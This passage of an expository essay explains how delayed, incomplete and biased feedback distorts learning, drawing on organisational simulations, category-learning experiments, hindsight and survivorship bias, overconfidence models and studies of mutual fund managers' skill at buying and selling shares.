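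The last column comes from 3,000 runs with randomly chosen delays, beliefs about delays and other settings. Regression had the highest average output but lost the most for each period of error in the believed delay. A manager who analyses the data thoroughly but matches results to the wrong decisions will reach a precise but wrong conclusion.

In another set of runs, the first activity took up to 16 periods to have an effect, but the managers believed it worked immediately. As the delay grew, all four eventually did worse than a manager who picks a division at random and never changes it, which gives 74.5% of the best output on average. Many managers also stopped experimenting, because every small change they tried seemed to make things worse.

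The formula shows how this happens. Suppose the manager starts with equal shares, which give an output of 33.3, and the first activity is the slow one.

| New division | Output at first | Output after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 33, 17 (the best) | 29.7 | 36.4 |
| 17, 42, 42 (half as much of the slow activity) | 37.3 | 26.4 |

A manager who expects immediate effects will reject the best division and adopt the bad one. When output later collapses, they will look for the cause in whatever they did most recently.

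Rahmandad and colleagues took the idea from fieldwork by Repenning and Sterman in a manufacturing company. In their illustration, a plant manager expects an improvement programme to pay off in three months, but it takes a year. After three months output is still down, because the programme has taken workers' time away from production. The manager abandons it and presses everyone to work harder. Output rises, which seems to prove the manager right. Repenning and Sterman found that real managers in this position came to believe firmly that their workers were lazy and that improvement programmes did not work.

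In the published version of their model, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009) report that all four ways of learning reliably find the best division when the manager judges the delay correctly, so the harm comes mainly from misjudging the delay. Rahmandad and colleagues accept that an intelligent manager, unlike the simulated ones, would sooner or later question the assumed delay, but they doubt that this would be easy. Researchers took decades to agree on how long capital investment takes to have an effect, and a manager who has settled on a poor division sees nothing in the output to suggest that the assumed delay is wrong. Investors are in much the same position. If cheap shares typically take six years to recover, an investor who allows them only two will see a long series of apparent failures.

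### More histories to learn

Delay also makes the problem itself larger when results depend on a sequence of actions. Rahmandad (2008), in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, simulated organisations that choose among three actions in each period. With a delay of K periods, the value of the next action depends on the last K actions. There are 3^K possible histories of that length and three ways to continue each of them, so the organisation has

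3^(K+1)

values to learn. That is nine for a delay of one period, 243 for four periods and 2,187 for six. In the simulations, each extra period of delay multiplied the time needed to learn by about 2.6. Learning with a six-period delay therefore took about 120 times as long as with a one-period delay.

The best strategy was to take an action that brought nothing for K periods and then collect the reward. At first the organisations undervalued the early steps, because these had never brought a reward, and often gave up before reaching the end. Rahmandad examined ten runs with a four-period delay, and only one organisation had found the best strategy. The others had settled into different repeating routines, though all faced the same problem. In other runs the rewards changed halfway through, and making the organisations experiment as freely as new ones did not help, because they soon went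 back to acting on their old beliefs.

Organisations that tried all the actions evenly for the first 60% of a run did much better. Even with a six-period delay, 84% of them found the best strategy, but those runs lasted 24,000 periods. The exponential growth also depends on treating every history as a separate thing to learn. Someone who already understands why a patient strategy should work has much less to learn, if they are right.

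### People running a simulated firm

Rahmandad and Gary (2020) ran two experiments, reported in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, in which people managed a simulated service firm. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, apparently an early report of the first experiment, describes the design. Participants chose how much to pay staff and how to organise the staff's work. They could take a "low road" of cheap labour and simple tasks, or a "high road" of better pay, training and teamwork. The high road was eventually 50% more profitable, but it required spending before it brought in any money.

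The experimenters recruited 859 people online. A third passed a strict test of attention and understanding, and 249 completed the experiment attentively. The experimenters randomly assigned these people to a simulated firm with short or long delays, and with or without random noise in its results. Each person ran the firm four times, for 24 simulated quarters each time, and then chose a final strategy. They had a financial incentive to find the strategy with the best long-run performance.

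Longer delays moved people's final choices towards the low road, in both pay and the organisation of work. Without noise, the long delay lowered the performance of the chosen strategy by 3,448 points on the simulation's scale. Noise lowered it by 1,603 points when delays were short, but made almost no difference when they were long. The effect of delay is clear, but delay, noise and the participants' backgrounds together accounted for only 7% of the variation in people's performance.

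Rahmandad and Gary found that experienced managers also drifted towards strategies with quick returns. Delay and uncertainty also made people stick with the strategy they had favoured at the start. Managers were more confident in these initial beliefs than the general participants, and did worse than them when the simulated firm did not work as the managers expected.

Slow results give investors little reason to change their minds, whether they are right or wrong. An investor who starts out believing in patience may therefore stay patient for decades without having learned that it works.

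### Delays of a few seconds

Each of these participants went through the simulated firm's full cycle several times in one sitting. Psychologists have also studied delays in real time, but mostly very short ones. In much of this work, people learn to categorise patterns whose stripes differ in width and tilt. In a rule-based task, a person can put the rule into words, for example that wide, steep stripes belong to category A. In an information-integration task, the category depends on width and tilt together in a way that is hard to put into words. This is somewhat like the judgements of the neonatal nurses who could recognise an infection before they could explain how.

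According to the COVIS theory, people learn the two tasks with different brain systems. One tests verbal rules, and the other gradually links what a person sees to a response. The second system relies on brain cells that stay active for only a few seconds after the response, so later feedback would not strengthen the link. Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003), in *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, tested this prediction with delays of 2.5, 5 and 10 seconds. Delay had no effect on rule-based learning, but it made people less accurate in the information-integration task, where more of them used verbal rules that did not fit. Smith, Boomer and colleagues, in *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning*, withheld feedback until the end of each block of trials. Their participants could still learn rules, but information-integration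 learning disappeared.

Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, argued that the passage of time might not be the cause. In the earlier experiments, another striped pattern, different on each trial, had filled the gap before the feedback. When they repeated this procedure with 130 students, a five-second delay again badly impaired information-integration learning. Half of the 32 students in that group never did reliably better than chance, compared with four of the 30 who got feedback after half a second. Then they replaced the changing striped pattern with a fixed cross-hatched one, and the effect of the delay largely disappeared. They suggest that the striped patterns had interfered with people's memory of what they had just seen.

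Other results suggest that delay can also impair the learning of explicit rules. Ell, Ing and Maddox (2009), in *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning*, found that it did so when the task placed heavy demands on working memory. In *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (2025), participants who learned a rule that combined two conditions were right 82% of the time with immediate feedback and 74% with deferred feedback. These figures exclude people who failed to learn at all, 17 in the deferred group and three in the immediate group, so they probably understate the harm.

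Studies that did not use striped patterns also provide evidence that separate brain systems learn from immediate and delayed feedback. Foerde and Shohamy (2011), in *Feedback timing modulates brain systems for learning in humans*, studied people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs the striatum, a region deep in the brain that is involved in learning from reward. These patients had trouble learning from immediate feedback, but not from feedback that came a few seconds later. In brain scans of healthy people, learning from immediate feedback activated the striatum, while learning from delayed feedback activated the hippocampus, which is important for remembering events. *The Role of the N170 in Linking Stimuli to Feedback* cites evidence that amnesic patients with probable damage around the hippocampus have trouble learning only when feedback is delayed. However, *Motivational Biases in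 Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* cites recordings of brain activity in which the two kinds of feedback share some mechanisms, so the separation is not complete.

Laboratory experiments with delays of seconds do not establish how delays of years affect learning. Brain activity that lasts a few seconds ends long before a one-year wait does, so it cannot explain why a ten-year wait would be worse. An investor who learns from an old purchase has to remember it or look it up, and these experiments barely test how well people do that. They do make it plausible that late outcomes are poorly suited to the gradual, wordless kind of learning behind some intuitions. But Dunn and colleagues made much of the best-known effect disappear by changing the picture on the screen, so an argument about investors should not rely heavily on that effect.

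### When students benefit from waiting

Delayed feedback sometimes works better than immediate feedback. Sumeracki's *Delayed and Immediate Feedback in the Classroom* describes two experiments that Mullet and colleagues published in 2014. University engineering students could see the feedback on their weekly homework either right after the deadline or a week later. In the first experiment, one group looked at the feedback an average of four days after doing the work, and the other group 12 days after. The group that waited longer scored about 8% higher in exams, although they spent less time on the feedback. In the second experiment, each student received both kinds, and delayed feedback again worked better. Yet 79% of the students said they had benefited a lot more from the immediate feedback.

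Late feedback probably helped the students because it spaced out their learning. People remember material better when they return to it after a gap than when they see it twice in quick succession, and late feedback brings them back to a problem they have begun to forget. The exams asked the students to apply what they had learned to new problems, so the benefit went beyond recalling facts.

Waiting for feedback may well help an investor remember an accounting rule, but it does not help them find out whether a cue is useful. A homework problem has a correct answer that stays the same during the delay, so a student can compare the feedback with the question and see where they went wrong. A rise in a share price is one noisy result with many possible causes, and it comes without a worked solution. To learn whether customer loyalty is a useful cue, the investor has to combine many such results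 with an accurate memory of how loyal each company's customers once seemed.

### Remembering the original judgement

Even an investor who identifies the right decision has to compare the outcome with what they expected, and memory distorts this comparison. In the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how predictable it was. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had. This bias was more common among students asked months later than among those asked after about two weeks.

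Suppose an investor gives a company a 40% chance of doubling its sales in ten years, and the company does. The forecast was 60 percentage points too low. If the investor now remembers having said 70%, the error seems to be only 30 points. Someone who adjusts their beliefs in proportion to their errors will then make half the adjustment they should. They will also feel that they saw it coming and be more confident about the next forecast. Unless they wrote down the original figure, they can't notice the mistake.

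## How the outcomes that arrive can teach the wrong lesson

An investor could write down every forecast, wait the full ten years, compare each forecast with the result, and still learn the wrong lesson. The results they see may not be representative of all the results, or their own actions may have influenced those results. Waiting longer fixes neither problem and can make some distortions worse.

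### A high success rate with no ability to choose

In 1978 Hogarth and another psychologist, Hillel Einhorn, set out to explain why people stay confident in judgements that predict very little. They pointed to clinicians, whose predictions had shown low and sometimes zero validity. They later summarised their explanation in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981).

People who act on a judgement usually see results only for the cases they accepted, as the personnel manager did with job applicants. The success rate among these cases depends partly on the person's judgement, but also on the base rate (the share of all cases that would succeed anyway), the selection ratio (the share that the person accepts), and any treatment effect, such as the mentoring that helped the manager's favoured recruits. Einhorn and Hogarth combined these factors in a formal model, in which people could become and stay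 overconfident in poor judgement under a wide range of conditions.

The same thing can happen to an investor in private companies. In a made-up example, four investors each consider 200 companies and back 40. Two of them also give advice and introductions, which rescue half of their companies that would otherwise have failed.

| Investor | Companies that would succeed unaided | Successes among the 40 backed | Successes among the 160 rejected |
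|---|---|---|---|
| A: chooses at random, gives no help | 60% | 24 (60%) | 96 (60%) |
| B: chooses at random, gives help | 60% | 32 (80%) | 96 (60%) |
| C: chooses worse than at random, gives help | 60% | 30 (75%) | 100 (63%) |
| D: chooses well, gives no help | 20% | 16 (40%) | 24 (15%) |

Only D is any good at choosing companies. The companies D backed were more than twice as likely to succeed as those D turned down, yet D has the lowest success rate of the four. C would have done better choosing at random, but sees three out of four deals succeed and, like the others, doesn't see the last column.

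An investor with slight ability can look highly skilled by backing only a small share of the companies they rate (a low selection ratio). If the investor's ratings have a correlation of only 0.2 with how good the companies turn out to be, and 60% of all companies succeed, backing the top fifth gives a success rate of about 71%, and backing the top twentieth gives about 75%.

The base rate also depends on what the investor counts as a success. Someone who counts any profit will have a high success rate in a decade when the whole market rises. Investors in listed shares have the advantage of being able to look up the prices of companies they rejected. But they have to keep a list of those companies, and Einhorn and Hogarth note that people tend to ignore what did not happen and seldom look for evidence against their own views.

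### Results that disappear or stop early

Survivorship bias arises when failures drop out of the record. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of mutual fund companies that drop their worst funds, which makes the average past return of the remaining funds too high. They distinguish this from selection bias, in which people choose to look at only some cases. Journalists do this when they study successful businesses to learn why businesses succeed, and investors do it when they judge a fund by the best of its related funds.

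Survivorship can make a harmful feature look like a useful cue. Suppose that over a decade, half of the companies that borrow heavily go bankrupt and the other half triple in value, while every cautious company doubles. On average, the heavy borrowers end up worth 1.5 times their starting value, compared with 2 times for the cautious companies. But an investor who studies only the surviving companies will find that the heavy borrowers tripled, and may conclude that heavy borrowing is a sign of a good investment. This problem grows with time. If 5% of the remaining companies disappear each year, 5% are missing after one year and about 40% after ten.

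With a censored observation, the learner knows that the result passed some point but not by how much. Hogarth and colleagues describe managers who can see how far an employee falls short of a target, but not how much more an employee who meets it could have done. An investor who always sells when a share has doubled has the same problem. Suppose that, of ten equal purchases, five would fall to half their price, four would end at twice their price and one would end at twenty times. Holding them all would multiply the investor's money by about three. Selling at double would multiply it by only 1.25, and the record would contain five identical successes. The investor couldn't learn what distinguished the company that rose twentyfold, because they stopped watching it when its price doubled.

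Censoring is easier to correct than survivorship, provided the investor recorded when and why each observation stopped. If a company had doubled in value by then, the investor can treat the result as "at least double" and, if the company is listed, look up what happened next. An investor who ignores censored cases, or treats the last observed value as the final one, will underestimate how much the best companies gain.

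### When a bad start ends the experiment

Sometimes learners cause the gap in the record themselves. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called one version of this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. Suppose an investor's first two purchases of retail companies go badly, and they never buy another. This does no harm if retailers are poor investments, but if the investor was unlucky, the error will last, because they have stopped collecting the results that would correct it. An investor who was lucky with retailers will keep buying them and eventually learn that the early gains were luck.

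*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) showed that the bias remains even if the learner only samples an option less after poor results, rather than dropping it. In the main example, the learner sees two results from an option whose true average is zero, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Ten new results dilute a lucky start much more than one new result dilutes an unlucky one. The expected final average is therefore 2/12, or about 0.17, after a start averaging +1, but −2/3, or about −0.67, after a start averaging −1.

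Good and bad starts are equally likely, so the estimate is too low on average. For k first results, then h more after a good start or l more after a bad one, the expected error is

−σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π)(k + l)(k + h)),

where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. With two, ten and one, this gives −0.141σ, and about 59% of learners end up below the true value. If the learner gives up completely after a bad start, so that l is zero, the error grows to −0.235σ.

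The learner in this example makes no calculation error, since they just take an average. A learner who also adjusts correctly for sample size is unbiased on average, but Denrell proves that most such learners still underestimate the option when results and initial beliefs are normally distributed. The error is proportional to σ, so it is larger for options with more variable results. This fits Denrell and March's finding that people who repeat what has worked will avoid risky and unfamiliar options, even if they don't dislike risk.

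Denrell and March also found that slower adaptation reduces the bias, though it makes people persist longer with options that really are bad. Slow feedback may therefore give an investor some protection. Someone who buys a retailer every year will own ten before the first ten-year result arrives, so they cannot give up after two because of poor results. They lose this protection if they react to early price falls.

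The hot stove effect makes people too pessimistic about the options they avoid, while the investors in the table could become too optimistic about the ones they choose. The same person can easily make both mistakes, because they never see how the options they turned down would have done.

### Judging the decision by the result

A complete record can still mislead someone who reads too much into each result. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed that people rated the same decision more favourably when it had turned out well than when it had turned out badly, an effect called outcome bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a 2023 paper by Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, repeated Baron and Hershey's first experiment with 692 people, compared with 20 in the original. It had separate groups judge the successes and the failures, whereas each original participant had judged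 both. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, a page in a database of replications, reports that the 2023 study found the bias again.

Hindsight bias changes what people think they could have predicted, while outcome bias changes how good they think the decision was. Considering the result can be reasonable when the observer does not know what the decision-maker knew. A good result is then some evidence of a good decision, but usually weak evidence. Suppose a client thinks an investor is equally likely to be skilled, and right 55% of the time, or guessing, and right 50% of the time. One successful call should raise the client's estimate of the chance that the investor is skilled from 50% to 52.4%.

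Einhorn and Hogarth suggest that people give outcomes too much weight because they have learned from outcomes all their lives and because outcomes are easy to see. To judge the reasoning behind a decision, a person has to understand the task, and a client who understood investing that well might not need the investor.

People may also interpret their own successes and failures differently. In *Learning to be Overconfident*, Gervais and Odean (2001) modeled a trader who infers their own ability from results but takes too much credit for successes. In the model, the trader's overconfidence grows on average early in their career, then shrinks with experience.

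A simpler version of the model shows how long this can take. Suppose skilled traders are right 60% of the time and unskilled traders 50%, and a trader starts out thinking they are equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. Each success should multiply the odds that they are skilled by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each failure should multiply them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A trader who takes slightly too much credit might multiply by 1.224 (2% too much) or 1.26 (5% too much) after a success. The table follows traders who have no skill and have been right exactly half the time.

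| Calls so far | Belief in own skill, no bias | With 2% too much credit | With 5% too much credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 45% | 52% |
| 100 | 11% | 26% | 60% |
| 200 | 2% | 11% | 69% |
| 400 | under 0.1% | 1% | 83% |

With the smaller bias, the gap between what the trader believes and what they should believe rises to about 14 percentage points after 100 calls, then closes. With the larger bias, a success and a failure together multiply the odds by 1.26 × 0.8 = 1.008, so the trader grows more confident in a skill they do not have for as long as they trade. The threshold is this low because skilled and unskilled traders have similar hit rates, so each result should change the odds only a little.

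Someone who makes 500 calls a year would get through all 400 calls in under ten months. At 20 calls a year, overconfidence would peak after five years and take another fifteen to fade. At two calls a year, the peak would come after fifty years, so an investor could spend an entire career growing more overconfident.

### Signals that arrive before the real outcome

Over ten years, investors see prices, valuations, sales, comments from clients, and money coming in or going out. They can learn from all of these whether or not they mean to.

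An early signal is informative if it would probably have looked different had the judgement been wrong. Suppose an investor buys a software company because they think its customers will find it hard to leave. They expect an 80% chance of high renewals in the first year if they are right, and a 40% chance if they are wrong. High renewals would then double the odds that they are right, raising a probability of 50% to 67%. Even good news should not change the investor's confidence if it was equally likely either way.

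For a trader who holds a position for a day, that day's price move is the outcome. For an investor who holds for ten years, if yearly returns are independent, the first year accounts for a tenth of the variance of the final result and doesn't help predict the other nine. A fall in price can even be good news for an investor who wants to buy more, if the business hasn't changed.

Investors can also choose which price moves to count. *Disposed to Be Overconfident* (Gödker, Odean and Smeets, 2026) argues that people judge their skill by the number of shares they have sold at a gain or a loss, and overlook gains and losses on shares they still hold. Most investors are quicker to sell winners than losers, a habit researchers call the disposition effect, so their completed sales look better than their portfolio.

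In an experiment by Gödker and colleagues, 301 people chose from simulated stocks. Good stocks had a 60% chance of rising in each period, and ordinary ones had a 40% chance. A computer regularly sold one stock from each person's portfolio, picking winners for one randomly chosen group and losers for the other. On average, 7.7 of the eight sales were at a gain in the first group, compared with one in the second. The two groups had chosen equally well, averaging about 5.8 good stocks per person out of 18 purchases, and had earned almost the same. They could also see the gains and losses on the stocks they still held, which counted towards their pay. Yet the people whose winners had been sold were more confident that they would beat most others if they played again. In a second experiment, people whose winners had been sold went on to buy more risky stocks.

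The computer's choice of what to sell caused the difference, so this is good evidence that completed sales affect confidence. The effect may be small outside the laboratory. Among 1,479 clients of a Dutch bank, each additional sale at a gain, net of sales at a loss, was associated with a rise of only 0.36 percentage points in clients' estimates of their own rank, after controlling for their actual rank. But those figures cover a single year, and the effect could build up over many.

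Private companies and buildings have no daily market price, so someone has to estimate what they are worth. The estimate is informative when an outsider who has seen the accounts is willing to pay that price. It is much less informative when it comes from the manager who chose the investment, because a mistaken belief that led the manager to buy can also distort the valuation.

Appraisals may also lag behind the true value, which makes results look steadier than they are. If each year's reported return is 40% of the latest true return plus 60% of the previous reported return, the long-run average return stays the same, but the measured standard deviation of returns halves. A fund with a true information ratio of 0.5 will then appear to have a ratio of 1, and its manager will seem to need four years to show skill instead of 16. This error comes from treating the reported years as independent,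 when each one largely repeats the year before.

Praise from clients is informative if they know something the investor doesn't, as a client who works in the industry might. Otherwise, clients mostly praise what they can see, such as recent returns and a confident explanation. New money often follows good recent returns too, so a manager who treats a good year and the inflow after it as two separate signs of skill is counting the same year twice.

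New money can also change the results. If the manager uses it to buy more of the same shares in small companies, the purchases may push up the prices. The fund then reports better returns and attracts more clients. Like the doctor who spread typhoid, the manager has helped to create the evidence for their own judgement. The process can reverse when clients leave.

| Early signal | When it is informative | What else can produce it |
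|---|---|---|
| Price move | The bet was about the price over that period | Market swings, fashion, the investor's own buying |
| Gain on a sale | The investor also counts the shares they still hold | A habit of selling winners first |
| Appraised value | An independent buyer would pay it | The beliefs behind the purchase, or last year's value |
| Client praise | The client has knowledge of their own | Recent returns, a persuasive manner |
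| New money | The new clients have examined the reasoning | Recent returns, marketing |

### Why more data may not help

Enough results would eventually correct some of these errors, but not all of them. Denrell points out that the bias from cutting back after a bad start disappears in the long run if the learner keeps sampling. The trader with the milder bias also eventually recognises their lack of skill. Both errors can last an investor's whole career, but a larger sample reduces them.

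A larger sample does not help when the gap is systematic. If n results each contain independent noise with variance s², and all of them share a systematic error b, the expected squared error of their average is

s²/n + b².

More data shrinks only the first term. Investor B, who chose companies at random and then helped them, had an 80% success rate, and 20 of those 80 percentage points came from the help. The 95% range around that rate runs from about 68% to 92% after 40 deals, and from about 79% to 81% after 4,000. By then B knows the success rate very precisely but still has no evidence of being able to choose good companies.

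Following the companies B rejected would not be enough. B would find that 60% of them succeeded, compared with 80% of those B backed, and could mistake the difference for skill at choosing. To separate the effect of choosing companies from the effect of helping them, B would have to decide which companies to help independently of which ones B chose. Hogarth and colleagues warn that even people who know their record is incomplete may have no clear way to correct for what is missing.

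Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who gives better service to the customers he expects to tip well. They do tip well, perhaps only because of the service. To find out, he could serve some of them badly and give good service to some customers he expects to tip poorly, but he would lose money if his judgement was right. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understood this problem would necessarily choose to learn. The waiter would have his answer within a few weeks, whereas an investor would have to put clients' money into some companies they thought were bad and wait ten years.

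## What experience teaches fund managers

Professional investors make far more investment decisions than most people, so if practice builds skill at picking shares, their results should show it. Kahneman (2011), in *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, described looking for this skill at a firm that advised very wealthy clients and had invited him to give a talk. According to CFA Institute, he asked for data before the talk and received the investment results of 25 advisers over eight consecutive years. Each year's results were the main factor in an adviser's bonus.

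Kahneman ranked the advisers in each year and calculated the correlation between the rankings for every pair of years. If some advisers were consistently better than others, they would tend to rank high year after year. The 28 correlations averaged 0.01, and he concluded that the firm was paying bonuses for luck.

Twenty-five advisers are enough to rule out large differences in skill, but not small ones. If only luck separated the advisers, the correlation for a single pair of years would typically miss zero by about 1/√24, or 0.20, and the average of 28 pairs by about 0.04. Now suppose that skill really did vary between advisers, with a standard deviation of one percentage point a year, and that luck added a standard deviation of four points. The expected correlation between two years would be

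1² / (1² + 4²) = 0.06.

If advisers' skill had a standard deviation of one point a year, about one adviser in six would beat the average colleague by more than a point a year for their whole career. The expected correlation between advisers' results in different years would still be only 0.06, which a sample of this size cannot reliably distinguish from the observed average of 0.01. If the standard deviation were two points, the expected correlation would be 0.20, and an average of 0.01 would be very unlikely.

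Kahneman's criticism of the bonuses holds either way, because even with the one-point spread, luck would account for 94% of the variation in a year's scores. But the data don't rule out that some of the advisers had skill. They also don't show whether the advisers as a group beat the market, since 25 equally brilliant advisers would also produce a correlation of about zero.

### Skill before and after costs

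Researchers have records of thousands of mutual funds, which pool many investors' money, but still disagree about how much skill the managers have. In 2010 the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French published an influential study of American share funds. Emory (2011), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns (Digest Summary)*, explains that Fama and French began with what they called equilibrium accounting. All investors together own the whole market, so one active investor can beat it before costs only at another's expense, and active investors as a group must do worse than the market after costs.

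Some funds could still be good, so Fama and French tested whether the best funds had done better than luck would allow. They subtracted each fund's average excess return from its monthly returns, then drew months at random to create 10,000 artificial histories in which no fund had any skill. Some funds looked excellent even in these histories. If the best real funds did better than the best funds in nearly all the artificial histories, some of those real funds probably had skill.

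Fama and French found that the true excess return was negative for most active funds after costs. They also found evidence that, before costs, some managers had skill and others were worse than average. Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance* reports that Fama and French expected low-cost index funds, which track the market, to do about as well as a portfolio of the top 3% of active funds.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, reached a much more favourable conclusion by measuring skill in dollars:

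value added = money under management × excess return before fees.

Peter Lynch's record at Fidelity's Magellan fund illustrates the difference between a manager's percentage margin over the benchmark and the dollar value he adds. In his first five years, Lynch beat the benchmark by 2% a month on about $40 million. In his last five years, he beat it by only 0.2% a month, but the fund eventually grew to more than $10 billion, so the value he added rose from less than $1 million a month to over $20 million.

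Both studies can be right, because a skilled manager attracts money until clients no longer earn more than the benchmark. Berk and Richard Green proposed this explanation in 2004. Suppose a manager could beat the benchmark by 3% a year on a very small fund, but every additional $100 million lowers this excess return by one percentage point as good ideas run out. The fee is 1%. Investors keep adding money while they expect to gain, so the fund grows to $200 million, where the 1% excess return just covers the fee. A better manager, who could beat the benchmark by 5% on a very small fund, attracts $400 million before this happens. Clients of both funds earn the benchmark return after fees, although the better manager adds $4 million a year, compared with $2 million for the first.

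Berk and van Binsbergen found that the average fund added about $3.2 million a year and that differences between funds lasted for as long as ten years. In a 2013 draft, they put the average at about $2 million and reported that a manager in the top 10% added about $24 million. If those figures are comparable, the funds outside the top 10% together added nothing. That is closer to Fama and French's view than the average alone suggests, since Fama and French also found some talent among the best managers but considered it economically small because they measured it as a percentage.

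The results also depend on the benchmark. Berk and van Binsbergen compared funds with Vanguard index funds that investors could have bought, and found that clients roughly broke even after fees. When they used theoretical portfolios with no trading costs, clients appeared to lose. In the 2013 draft, they attributed about half of the average value added to spreading clients' money over many investments (diversification), and the other half to picking shares and timing the market. Value added also reflects everything the fund company contributes, so it does not isolate the manager's judgement.

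Researchers also disagree about how to test for skill. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) found that Fama and French's method can fail to detect skill even when some funds have large excess returns, and that a competing method from 2006 detects skill far too often, even when no fund has any. *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) estimated that 75% of funds had an excess return of zero after expenses, and that skilled funds almost disappeared between 1996 and 2006. But *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou) showed by simulation that, when a fund's true excess return is plus or minus 2% a year, this method misclassifies it as zero 65% of the time. Fund returns are so noisy that researchers have trouble identifying good managers even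 with the whole industry's records, and each manager has only one record to learn from.

A fund's growth makes that record harder to interpret. A manager in Lynch's position who looked only at percentage returns might have concluded that their skill was declining.

### Good purchases and poor sales

A fund's return combines hundreds of decisions, and a manager might be good at some and bad at others. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) examined purchases and sales separately, using daily records of 783 share portfolios between 2000 and 2016. The records covered 2.4 million purchases and 2.0 million sales. The average portfolio was worth $573 million and held shares in 78 companies. Most of the managers each worked for one large client, typically a pension fund, and chose companies by studying their accounts and talking to their executives. They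 kept each holding for at least 15 months on average.

The managers were better than most, and their portfolios beat their benchmarks by an average of about 2.6% a year. Alex Imas, one of the study's four co-authors, said in a Charles Schwab interview that the managers in the data tended to be confident of their ability and to want someone to evaluate it.

To judge a purchase, Akepanidtaworn and colleagues compared the stock with one that the manager already held, chosen at random. To judge a sale, they supposed that the manager had kept the stock and sold a random holding instead. If R stands for the return over the following period, then

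gain from a purchase = R(bought) − R(held)

gain from a sale = R(held) − R(sold),

where R(held) is the average return of the manager's holdings. This is a fair test of selling because the manager could always have followed the random strategy. Comparing the sold stock with the benchmark would be less useful, because managers can't sell a benchmark they do not own.

| Time after the trade | Purchases compared with random buying (percentage points) | Sales compared with random selling (percentage points) |
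|---|---|---|
| 28 days | +0.34 | +0.03 |
| 90 days | +0.58 | −0.21 |
| 180 days | +0.83 | −0.50 |
| 270 days | +0.98 | −0.69 |
| One year | +1.16 | −0.80 |

These figures allow for four common kinds of investment risk. When Akepanidtaworn and colleagues changed the adjustment for risk, left out small or rarely traded companies, or ignored the first week after each trade, the one-year gain from purchases ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5 points, and the loss from sales from about 0.5 to 1.0 points. The sizes are uncertain, but purchases showed a gain and sales a loss every time. Portfolios with a one-point better result on sales beat their benchmarks by about 0.23 points more a year, and the figure for purchases was similar.

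Imas pointed out that these managers could do worse than random at selling only because they were good at buying. If every holding had the same prospects, it would not matter which one a manager sold. But their portfolios contained valuable stocks, and they sold some of them too early.

Akepanidtaworn and colleagues think the managers gave most of their attention to buying. One manager told them that selling was just a way to raise cash for the next purchase. The trading records fit this description. Managers sold the stocks in their portfolios with the best and worst recent returns at rates more than 50% higher than stocks with middling returns. They showed no such preference when buying. Trading screens make recent winners and losers conspicuous, so a manager who needs cash in a hurry may consider only those.

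Among these conspicuous stocks, managers were most likely to sell ones in which they had never built up a large position, particularly if the stock had fallen. Sales of small, neglected positions did especially badly. Managers also sold badly when their portfolios had done poorly since the start of the quarter, and when they were selling many more stocks than they were buying. In the weeks when managers relied most on selling extreme performers, their sales trailed random selling by around two percentage points over the next year, with no clear loss in the weeks when they did so least.

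Earnings announcement days provide a better test of the attention theory because their dates are fixed in advance and the announcements draw managers' attention to stocks they already own. Managers' sales on those days did 1.54 points better over the next year than their other sales. The estimate has a standard error of 0.80, so the true improvement could be much smaller or larger. Sales on announcement days appear to have beaten random selling by about as much as purchases beat random buying. Purchases were no better on announcement days than on other days, as expected if managers already paid close attention when buying.

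An earnings announcement also brings new information, which could improve selling decisions even if attention made no difference. New information alone would not easily explain why buying decisions did not improve, but Imas acknowledged that he and his colleagues could not determine the cause without an experiment.

### Why years of selling had not helped

These managers sold almost as often as they bought, in the same markets, and the results of both took equally long to arrive. So delay alone cannot explain why they were good at one and bad at the other.

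Akepanidtaworn and colleagues suggest that the managers got better feedback on their purchases than on their sales. After a manager buys a stock, reports to the manager and the client include its return until it is sold. To evaluate sales, managers would need reports comparing the later returns of the stocks they sold with those of the stocks they kept, which common reporting standards do little to encourage. Some managers also discard the information themselves. One said, "When I sell, I'm done with it," and described deleting the company from the list of stocks to research.

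The study gives more direct evidence for inattention as a cause of poor sales than for poor feedback. It links poor sales to situations in which a manager was probably not thinking hard about them, but it does not compare managers who received reports on the stocks they had sold with managers who did not. Poor feedback could still explain why the inattention lasted, because a manager who never sees how much money careless selling loses has no reason to take more care. Clients may also contribute. They like to hear a persuasive story about a new investment, so having such a story helps a manager win business, while a well-judged sale is much harder to present.

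The table also suggests that reports on sales would need to cover a long period. After 28 days, the average sale looked no worse than a random one, and the loss built up only over the following year. A manager who checked sold stocks for just a month would see no problem. Purchases already showed a gain after a month, so early feedback on them gave the right impression.

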